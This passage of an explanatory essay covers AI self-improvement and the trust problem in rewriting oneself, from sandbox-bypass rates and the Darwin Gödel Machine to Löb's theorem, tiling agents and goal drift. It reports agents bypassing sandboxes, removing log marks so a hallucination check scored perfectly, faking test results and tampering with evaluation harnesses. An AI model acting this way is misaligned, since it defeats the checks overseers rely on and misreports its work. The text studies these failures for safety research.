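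The researchers also asked for 10,000 separate rewrites of an improver that ran new code inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The new code appeared to bypass the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12 per cent of GPT-3.5's. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate. The comments in the code contained reasons such as efficiency and nothing malicious. The changes were simple enough to find with a text search, and the models are now several generations old. The result is mainly useful as evidence that a system can weaken its own safeguards while pursuing an ordinary task.

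### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round it chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

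The archive keeps weaker agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. The procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, as did the language model.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents' improvements included better tools for editing files and making several attempts at a problem before choosing a solution. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so that the system could not benefit from its own improvements, progress soon tapered off.

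The SWE-bench figures now need some caution. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people had checked and judged solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the set, reported that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. These faults probably do not explain the whole gain. The first and last agents used the same model, so both could draw on whatever it had memorised, and the agent that developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's result.

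A smaller experiment produced a clear case of tampering. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes reported the results of a test it had not run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They had each agent mark its log whenever it used a tool, and treated any such marks in the model's own text as a sign that it was inventing tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points.

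Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing invented results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it still invented tool use. It had removed the marks that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. A system that kept only its highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress.

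The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible. The agent that removed the marks therefore may not have known it was defeating a check, although it did break an explicit instruction. It never touched the code that calculated its score. Lenat's remedy has the same weakness, because protecting the scoring program does not help if the system can still alter the evidence the program reads. In their safety discussion, the researchers suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. That part would need its own access to what the agent had actually done.

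### Later systems and their audits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what an agent should try to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that an agent can edit. On a test of predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the system's score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-built agent. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise exaggerates the improvement. In another test, the methods the system had learned for improving agents also worked on a different kind of task. The main experiments kept the evaluation and the choice of parent agents outside the agents' control.

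These fixed parts have not stopped agents from making changes that tamper with the harness, according to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026). A harness is the program that manages a language model's tools, memory and instructions. In a self-improving system, it may also run, score and record new versions. The audit counts a change as tampering if it compromises any of these functions. One example is a large, mostly harmless update in which two lines replace the recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

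To find a suitable auditor, Wang and colleagues planted examples of tampering in real updates and paired each with a harmless edit that appeared to do the same job. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna found 75 per cent of the planted cases and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless edits. The researchers then used it to examine published records from five systems. It flagged at least one problem in 63 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds, 74 per cent of the hyperagents' rounds and 18 per cent of AFlow's, the lowest of the five. Problems often persisted in the lineage that produced a system's best agent.

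The definition ignores intent, so those percentages include faults that could be carelessness, such as an incomplete set of results, and are not rates of deliberate cheating. False alarms may also add up, because one round can contain many edits. If an update had ten harmless edits and the auditor had a 6 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would report a problem in 46 per cent of such updates. The false alarm rate may be lower in practice, since the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering. The audit is stronger evidence that such faults are common than it is for any exact rate.

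Keeping the evaluation fixed also has a drawback, because agents may outgrow the test or learn to exploit its flaws. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets the evaluators change along with the agents. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it passes a check against known correct answers, which do not depend on any evaluator's opinion. This check serves the same purpose as Lenat's protected layer, but it is only possible where the correct answers are already known.

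*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that if the process that proposes changes can adapt to the evaluator, a system cannot escape the limits on verifying its successors by searching through changes instead of certifying them. The search may find a better program or one that benefits from the evaluator's mistakes, and both will get a high score.

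## Proving that a rewrite is safe

A proof can cover every case, while a test checks a new program on only some, and the program may pass by exploiting the test. Yudkowsky argued for proof in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He pointed out that even an AI with no reason to change its goals might change them by mistake while trying to improve something else.

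His model for avoiding such mistakes was the design of computer chips. Manufacturers can't patch a faulty chip after selling it, and a chip at the time might have 155 million transistors, so proving the design correct in advance is worthwhile. A formal proof consists of steps so small that a simple program can check each one, so a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. People can't check ten billion steps without missing an error, and the proof-finding programs of 2008 couldn't produce such a proof alone because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. Engineers therefore chose the intermediate results to aim for, one program found a formal proof of each, and another checked the steps.

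Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine an engineer's ability to invent large designs with a proof checker's reliability. It could then change itself a very large number of times and still know that its goals were stable. If the AI relied on tests, each rewrite would carry its own chance of a mistake, and those chances would add up. Proofs would all depend on the same axioms and checker, so if those were sound, later rewrites would be no riskier than the first.

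Proving a chip design correct requires a specification, and nobody has a comparable specification of Friendliness. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which code doesn't work the way its makers think, from philosophical failure, in which they set out to build the wrong thing. Proof helps only with technical failure. Yudkowsky had already warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a team might learn to preserve an invariant almost perfectly without understanding how to choose one that did what they expected.

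### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

The chapter refers readers to a related idea, the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, which need not be very good, and a second program that searches for proofs.
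2. The proof searcher has a list of axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe how each processor instruction changes the machine's memory, what the machine's own initial program is, what its makers know about the environment, and how to calculate utility.
3. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only with an axiom or with something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so they can't insert a false step. They also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*.
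4. The searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* now would produce more utility than leaving the program as it is.
5. When it finds one, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The machine can have an axiom that describes its whole program for the same reason that a program can contain its own text. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life, at time T:

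u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment, and E is the expected value given the machine's present state and environment. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could spend earning rewards, and the calculation accounts for this lost time.

Suppose the mail sorter is a Gödel machine with 1,000 minutes left to run. It sorts one letter a minute and gets a point for each, so it would earn 1,000 points if it never changed. The searcher is evaluating a rewrite that would double the sorter's speed but delete the searcher, for a total of 2,000 points. Suppose also that the present program, left alone, would find a way after 100 minutes to sort four letters a minute. Leaving it alone is then worth 100 + 4 × 900, or 3,700 points. This makes the target theorem for the first rewrite false. If the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove the theorem and won't make the change.

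Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites "globally optimal" because the machine compares each rewrite with leaving the program alone, and the value of leaving it alone includes the value of every rewrite it might find later. The machine therefore changes itself only when changing now is better than waiting. This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the initial search method. It doesn't mean that the machine will end up with the best possible program, and a machine that never proves a target theorem will never change. That could easily happen, because the machine has to prove something about the results of a search it hasn't finished.

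### What the Gödel machine cannot do

Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Some of those statements may be about useful rewrites. Other useful rewrites may have proofs too long for the machine to find in the time it has.

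Schmidhuber thought that these limits should not worry people, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Humans could not find such a proof either, but they often adopt useful changes without one. If a new sorting rule handles 500 old letters correctly, a programmer will probably install it, although the 501st might expose a mistake. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms about probability let it prove that the rule was a good bet.

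The machine also can't correct a wrong utility function, which its makers supply. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, describes the function as arbitrary and "user-defined". Suppose the makers meant the sorter to get complaints answered within 3 days but wrote 30. The machine may be able to rewrite the line that contains the 30, but only after proving that the change increases utility under the mistaken function. It would more likely prove that some way of delaying answers until the thirtieth day was optimal.

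The machine's axioms about the world can also be wrong. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1, and he assumes that only signals from outside can change those bits. If a fault lets the machine write to them directly, its proofs about reward will no longer be reliable. Even if the assumption is true, the machine might correctly prove that it can maximise reward by getting someone to send the right signal continuously, which would be wireheading.

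### Trusting a successor's proofs

If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the new program will go on to rewrite itself, so a proof that it is safe also has to cover later rewrites that nobody has thought of yet.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), named after Vernor Vinge, discusses the general form of this problem, which is how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent than it is. If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would already be at least as capable as the successor. But it may still be able to make more general predictions, just as people can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing its next move.

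Suppose the mail sorter takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It reasons in a system called T, which consists of axioms and rules of logic. The sorter wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. From the successor's code, the sorter can prove that

if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.

The sorter needs to reach a different conclusion:

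if the successor takes action b, then b is safe.

To conclude that its successor's actions will be safe, the AI needs to know that if the successor's proof system T proves an action b is safe, then b really is safe. It doesn't know which actions its successor will choose, so it needs this for every b. In effect, it needs the principle that whatever its successor proves is true.

A person who uses T probably already believes this principle, since there is little point in using axioms they think are false. But the sorter accepts only what T proves, and T can't prove the principle without becoming useless.

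### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb, a German-born mathematician, proved the relevant theorem in 1955. It applies to any system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

The letter φ stands for any statement T can express, and T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. The formula □φ is the statement, within T, that T has a proof of φ. The arrow means "implies". The theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can also prove φ.

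If T is consistent, there are statements φ for which it can't prove that □φ implies φ. One is 0 = 1. If T could prove that □(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it could prove 0 = 1, and it would be inconsistent. Since T can already prove that 0 is not 1, proving this implication would amount to proving that T never proves 0 = 1, which is the claim that T is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

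The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself:

L: if T proves L, then φ.

The method that lets a program contain its own text also lets T express L. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T. If there is a proof of L, then there is a proof of □L → φ, because L is the sentence □L → φ. There is then also a proof of □L, because T can check the proof of L. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by the supposition.

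This argument shows, inside T, that □L implies φ. That statement is L itself, so T proves L. T can also prove that it proves L, which gives □L. Since □L implies φ, T proves φ, with no evidence for φ except the principle that φ is true if T proves it.

### The Löbian obstacle

The mail sorter tried to prove that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe. If it could prove this for every action, Löb's theorem would give it a proof that every action is safe, including burning the archive. The sorter would then do anything. If T could also prove that burning the archive is unsafe, T would be inconsistent.

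This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even for actions that are plainly bad. Suppose the sorter has proved that burning the archive is unsafe, and only needs to verify that its successor won't do it. The successor will burn the archive only if T also proves that burning it is safe, so the sorter has to prove that T contains no such proof. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement is unprovable in T would prove that T is consistent, which T can't do. The sorter therefore can't rule out that their shared axioms are contradictory and that its successor will burn the archive as a result.

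The sorter could still approve a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be a system containing basic arithmetic and some facts about the post room. Let T₁ contain everything in T₀, plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ contain everything in T₁, plus the same principle about T₁. Now consider a chain of three agents, in which A builds B and B builds C:

| Agent | System it uses | Successor it can approve | Can it prove T₁ consistent? | Can it prove T₀ consistent? |
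|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | One using T₁ | Yes | Yes |
| B | T₁ | One using T₀ | No | Yes |
| C | T₀ | None using T₀ or anything stronger | No | No |

A can approve B because A's theory, T₂, includes the principle that whatever B's theory, T₁, proves is true. B can approve C in the same way, but C can't approve an agent like itself.

The loss can affect what the agents do. Suppose somebody offers them a useful program that also searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ and deletes the archive if it finds one. B can prove that the program is harmless, because if T₀ proved 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1. C has to refuse the program, even though C's descendants are supposed to be the more capable ones.

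A seed AI that expected to rewrite itself a million times could start with a million levels of trust above T₀, but each rewrite would use up one. Logicians can define systems that stand above infinitely many such levels, but the first step down from such a system leads to a particular level below it, and any ordinary descent of this sort ends after finitely many steps. Limits on memory don't remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to agents that consider only proofs below a certain length.

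### Keeping the checker fixed

One practical way around the obstacle is to keep part of the agent fixed. Suppose the mail sorter can rewrite the component that proposes actions, but not the checker, which must verify a proof for each proposal before the sorter acts. The sorter doesn't need to prove that a new proposer is trustworthy, since a bad proposal will fail the check. The programmers have to trust T, but they can have their own reasons for trusting it.

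In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for reconsidering programs that inspect and modify themselves, now that proof-checking tools and language models have improved. If every modification must come with a proof, programmers can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Language models could do some of the work that Yudkowsky's chip engineers did by hand, because a model's wrong proof does no harm if the checker rejects it.

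An agent with a fixed checker gives up part of what makes it a seed AI. It can't improve the checker, adopt better axioms, or approve a separate agent with a different checker. Lenat accepted a similar limitation when he protected part of Eurisko from modification. For many purposes, this would be a sensible tradeoff.

### Endless trust and the button nobody presses

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for a way to let the whole agent change. They called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at two MIRI workshops with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

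One repair from this work uses an endless sequence of systems, T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on. Every possible proof in standard set theory has a code number, and T(n) trusts T(n + 1) provided that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction. An agent can check this condition for its own n, and hardly any mathematician expects it ever to fail. But basic arithmetic can't prove that it never fails, so none of the systems can prove that the chain of trust continues forever. This blocks the usual argument from Löb's theorem.

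Each agent in the sequence can approve a successor, and no agent is the last. However, *Vingean Reflection* discusses a problem with this kind of trust, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or leave the decision to the next day's agent. It will leave the button alone if it can prove that it will be pressed later.

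Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that a later agent will press it. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that some later agent will press the button in either case. Having proved that it can safely leave the button alone, it does. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, although each has proved that a later one will.

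Their conclusion is false, so the systems that proved it are unsound, even if they are consistent. This repair overcomes the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from trusting successors it should trust, but it also makes the agent trust successors it shouldn't. A real agent would have a similar problem if it kept putting off a safety check because it expected a later, cleverer version to make sure the check got done.

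### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, avoids both problems for some goals. The agent's proof system includes a whole number k whose value the agent doesn't know. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next k steps. When it considers a successor that uses the same system, it trusts the successor's proofs only after replacing k with k − 1.

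Suppose the successor will act only if it has proved that nothing will go wrong for k steps after it takes over. The agent concludes that nothing will go wrong for k − 1 of those steps. It can check the present step directly, so it has covered all k steps, as required. (If k is zero, there are no steps to check.) The agent can therefore approve a successor with the same axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent claims only that a slightly weaker version of what the system proves is true.

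Because the agent's proof works for any value of k, people who trust the system can take k to be ten or ten million. But the agent itself has to allow for the possibility that k is very small, so it can't prove that its successors will have time to finish a ten-step plan. It would press the button today, even if pressing it next week would do more good, because it can't prove that a successor will have time to press it later. The repair therefore suits goals of avoiding harm at every step much better than goals that take time to achieve.

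In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggests a related change, in which the agent proves that there will be proofs that later actions are safe, instead of proving that the actions will be safe. He credits the idea to a forum comment written 13 years earlier. The agent still can't infer "this is safe" from "there will be a proof that this is safe", so people have to take that last step themselves by trusting the system.

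### Trust in probabilities

All these agents treat a proof as certain and give no weight to weaker evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that instead assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it runs longer. For example, it can assign a probability that the billionth digit of pi is 7 before it has calculated that digit.

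The idea comes from a market in which a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 60 cents therefore represents a probability of 60 per cent. An algorithm is a logical inductor if it sets prices so that no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

A logical inductor trusts its future self in roughly this sense:

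P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

P_now(φ) is the agent's present probability for φ, and P_later(φ) is its probability at some later time. If the agent learns that in a week it will be more than 90 per cent confident of φ, it should be at least about 90 per cent confident now.

Suppose a logical inductor kept pricing statements at 50 cents when it would predictably price them above 90 cents a week later. A trader could buy at 50 cents, sell a week later, and make more than 40 cents on every share. By repeating this, the trader would eventually make unlimited profits, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The inductor therefore has to correct its prices in the long run.

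The same method handles statements about the inductor's own beliefs. One example is the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no fast strategy can predict which side it will be on. The inductor avoids a contradiction because it is never certain of the exact price.

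*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, lists an inductor's "strong trust" in its own reasoning among the consequences of the condition. This is an advance on the proof-based agents because the inductor can trust its later conclusions without knowing what they will be. But the trust holds only in the long run, and the condition doesn't specify how long that is. Early on, an inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. The result also shows only that an inductor trusts later versions of the same algorithm about what is true, not that an agent should approve a rewritten algorithm or expect it to have the same goals.

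### Tiling without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to how agents choose actions. It studies agents that maximise expected utility and do not need to prove that an action is safe. A property of such an agent tiles, in the paper's sense, if the agent has no motive to change it. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any such agent would tile.

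Many ordinary ways of making decisions don't tile. In one example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives it $100, but only if it would have paid him on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or $45. After the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides at that point will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

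Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in, so it pays without rewriting itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as rewards depend only on what agents do and not on how they think. But they find the result unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

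In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember its first choice when making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2. It therefore presses red, although it would have done better to rewrite itself to press green.

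The main theorem assumes that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that the agent knows the general rule it will use to make later decisions, but not the decisions themselves, and that each self-modification changes only one future choice. Under these and two further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent reaches this result by reasoning about how it makes decisions, which the first theorem did not require.

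Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and expect that even the improved version they hope to build on logical induction will be "woefully unrealistic". One assumption requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken this assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices, provided that the errors average out to zero as it learns.

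The theorem also allows an agent that never *strictly* prefers to modify itself to be indifferent about doing so, like the ignorant agent that saw no difference between keeping its goal and becoming a stamp collector. Such an agent has no motive to remove a safeguard, but the theorem doesn't show that it would make any effort to keep one.

### Evidence instead of proof

People rarely trust anything because of a proof. They trust their own future judgement because it has mostly served them well, and companies replace software after testing the new version. For similar reasons, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Nobody knows how to state formally that a language model with billions of weights is safe, let alone prove it. One could therefore argue that the Löbian obstacle is a difficulty only for a kind of agent that nobody will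 build.

This is probably right as a prediction about real systems. Löb's theorem won't stop an AI made of neural networks from building a successor, and developers don't need to solve the problem to build a system that improves itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that their formal systems would work for agents that reason with probabilities. They left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself.

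Their work is more useful as a test of whether anyone understands self-trust. The agent in the obstacle has perfect logic, true axioms and a successor that follows the same rule, yet it can't justify building that successor. A theory of rational agents that gives this answer is missing something. If it can't explain why the agent should trust an exact copy, it probably can't explain how much evidence a less perfect agent needs before trusting something cleverer than itself. Demski and colleagues point out that people face the same question when they decide whether to trust an AI.

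Evidence from testing is incomplete when the successor will work in conditions that nobody has tested, though this doesn't show that proof is the right answer. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky tells a story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the army tried it, it did no better than chance. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story may not be true, but the failure it describes is familiar. He thought that an AI could likewise behave well while it was weaker than its programmers, then do something disastrous once it had options that it never had during testing.

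Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn by trial whether a permanent change to itself was a good one, because it will never have seen all the consequences. It has to judge the change partly by reasoning in advance.

Whether a rewrite needs proof depends on whether people can undo a mistake. If they can watch a successor and restore the old version when something goes wrong, testing may be enough, as it is for most software. Chip makers have a stronger reason to use proof because they can't patch a chip after it is made. Yudkowsky thought a smarter-than-human AI would be more like the chip, since people would be very unlikely to change it without its consent.

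Such an AI would also be much harder to prove anything about than a chip. Developers could still prove things about the smaller programs around it, such as that no command the AI can give will write to the file that holds its score. That wouldn't show that the AI was safe or that the score measured the right thing, but the AI would have one fewer way to tamper with its own evaluation.

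## How goals can change over many rewrites

When an AI tests its rewrites instead of proving them safe, each rewrite carries some chance of changing its goals by mistake. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 and independent for each rewrite. The original goals then survive n rewrites with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 rewrites.

| Chance of error per rewrite | Goals survive 100 rewrites | 1,000 rewrites | 10,000 rewrites |
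|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

An AI that rewrites itself 1,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals if each rewrite has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing them. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low, because testers would have to observe about 300,000 rewrites without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it.

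The result changes if the errors have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test has a flaw that makes every rewrite go wrong, and that no rewrite goes wrong otherwise. Each rewrite still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, but the goals now have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. This is better for a single AI, but if a thousand AIs use the same test, a flaw in it will make all of them go wrong.

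Later versions might also repair earlier mistakes. If a version with damaged goals has a 1 in 10 chance of restoring them at its next rewrite, the AI will have its original goals about 99 per cent of the time in the long run (0.1 ÷ 0.101). However, a version with different goals will judge the repair by those goals, just as the stamp collector refused to go back to saving lives. If 1 error in 100 destroys the wish to make repairs, permanent damage occurs on average once in 100,000 rewrites. The AI then has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 rewrites, but only a 37 per cent chance over 100,000.

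Goals can also shift gradually. If each of 1,000 rewrites moves them one point in a random direction, they will typically end up about 32 points from where they started, compared with 1,000 points if every rewrite moves them the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation by Lam and colleagues that treats drift as a random process. When nothing counteracted the drift, behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that number as a rough order of magnitude because real experience may vary much more or less than simulated experience.

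Comparing each version of an AI only with the one before makes small shifts easy to miss. If an alarm goes off at a difference of five points, an AI that drifts one point per rewrite will never trigger it when compared with its predecessor, but will trigger it at the fifth rewrite when compared with the original. Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that a community of AIs could keep copies of the original AI, with its original goal system, to spot developing problems. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for self-improving systems. The safeguard uses measurements from a calibration period to set limits on drift, so that it can catch deviations before they compound.

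### Early drift and later permanence

Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), part of his debate with Hanson, describes how drift in an AI's values might become permanent. In what he considered the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some may alter its values. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that its rewrites preserve its values, which never change after that.

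If an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering its goals by mistake in each rewrite, and learns to guarantee that rewrites preserve its goals only after the first 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that its goals will have changed by then. In that case, it will preserve the altered goals rather than the original ones.

He wanted a Friendly AI to have such a guarantee from the start, and to keep it through "a billion sequential self-modifications". For a 99 per cent chance of making that many without an error, the chance of error in each one would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. The guarantee would cover the standard by which the AI chooses its actions, not the results of those actions. For example, a mail-sorting AI could guarantee that every later version will try to get complaints answered, but not that they will be answered.

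Yudkowsky stated this scenario as his position and deliberately left out the justification. The early part is plausible because a system, like Eurisko, can be good enough to improve its code before it can predict all the effects. The later part has some support from Everitt and colleagues, whose realistic agent keeps its goals when it knows what its changes will do. But nobody has shown how a system could guarantee a long series of rewrites to its whole design. If an AI never learns to do this, its values may keep drifting instead of freezing.

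*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was more hopeful about early mistakes. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that "any error, no matter how horrifying, is correctable", provided that the AI somehow ended up with the necessary parts of its design complete and workable. A mature AI would then examine how it got its goals and undo the damage. The 2008 scenario concerns an AI whose makers never built those parts, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict. But in the earlier one, growing intelligence is mainly a means of repair, while in the later one it makes the damage permanent. Even an AI that started with the means of repair could lose them to drift, because they are also made of code.

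### What selection leaves untested

Drift is more likely to go in one direction when an AI improves by selection, which means producing many altered versions and keeping those that score best on a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine works much this way. Yudkowsky thought selection was less safe than deliberate self-modification because selection favors only what the test measures.

He imagined somebody copying an AI, altering the copies at random and keeping the best chess players. A change that improved the AI's chess but ruined its ability to do anything else would count as progress. If the AI began with a goal of reproducing and played chess only because winners got to reproduce, that goal would eventually become a simple desire to win, because the test never distinguishes between the two. The AI would learn to protect its pawns but not its own memory system, which no opponent ever attacks.

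The same would happen to a concern for people's welfare, which has no effect on a game of chess. Deliberate self-modification can preserve such a concern if the AI's self-image includes it, because the AI can then reject changes that it expects to damage the concern. Selection preserves it only if the tests check for it in enough different situations to tell real concern from an imitation that works in only a few. Yudkowsky doubted that any self-contained test could be as varied as the real world.

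He also questioned whether selection was efficient. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test a change. It can use the other 990 to design one change, or try many changes that each take less computing power to design. The last column below, which is not part of his example, gives the success rate each attempt needs for a 90 per cent chance that at least one works.

| Number of attempts | Thought per attempt | Testing per attempt | Success rate needed |
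|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 2.3% |

Random changes rarely help a large program, though one in 43 might work in a short sorting routine. At that rate, trying a hundred blind changes looks attractive. Yudkowsky expected selection to be useful mainly to very young AIs, which have little intelligence to apply to each change. The table also counts any change that passes the test as a success. An AI can consider what a change might do to the rest of its design if it uses 990 units on that change, but not if it uses none.

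Yudkowsky accepted that he might be wrong and that selection might be the only way to reach greater-than-human intelligence. In that case, he thought a Friendly AI could check each new version for damage to its goals. As in his wisdom tournaments, the checking would have two layers, one using a tenth of the AI's available capacity and the other using all of it. A failure of the weaker layer would end the process. He expected most damage to be obvious, and considered it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that a community of such AIs would accumulate enough hidden faults to cause a catastrophe.

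### Drift in current agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents built on language models become less safe as they change themselves. They looked separately at changes to the model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the program that determines how the agent uses the model.

To study changes to weights, researchers used models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the results. All the models became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Tests of two models every 10 steps showed that safety declined gradually over 200 steps of training. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the coding training.

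In the memory and workflow experiments, the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and recorded strategies that worked. Another system, AFlow, spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow for programming tasks. The researchers then measured how often each system refused requests to write harmful code. They also tried simple repairs. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and told AFlow to consider safety when choosing an answer.

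| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
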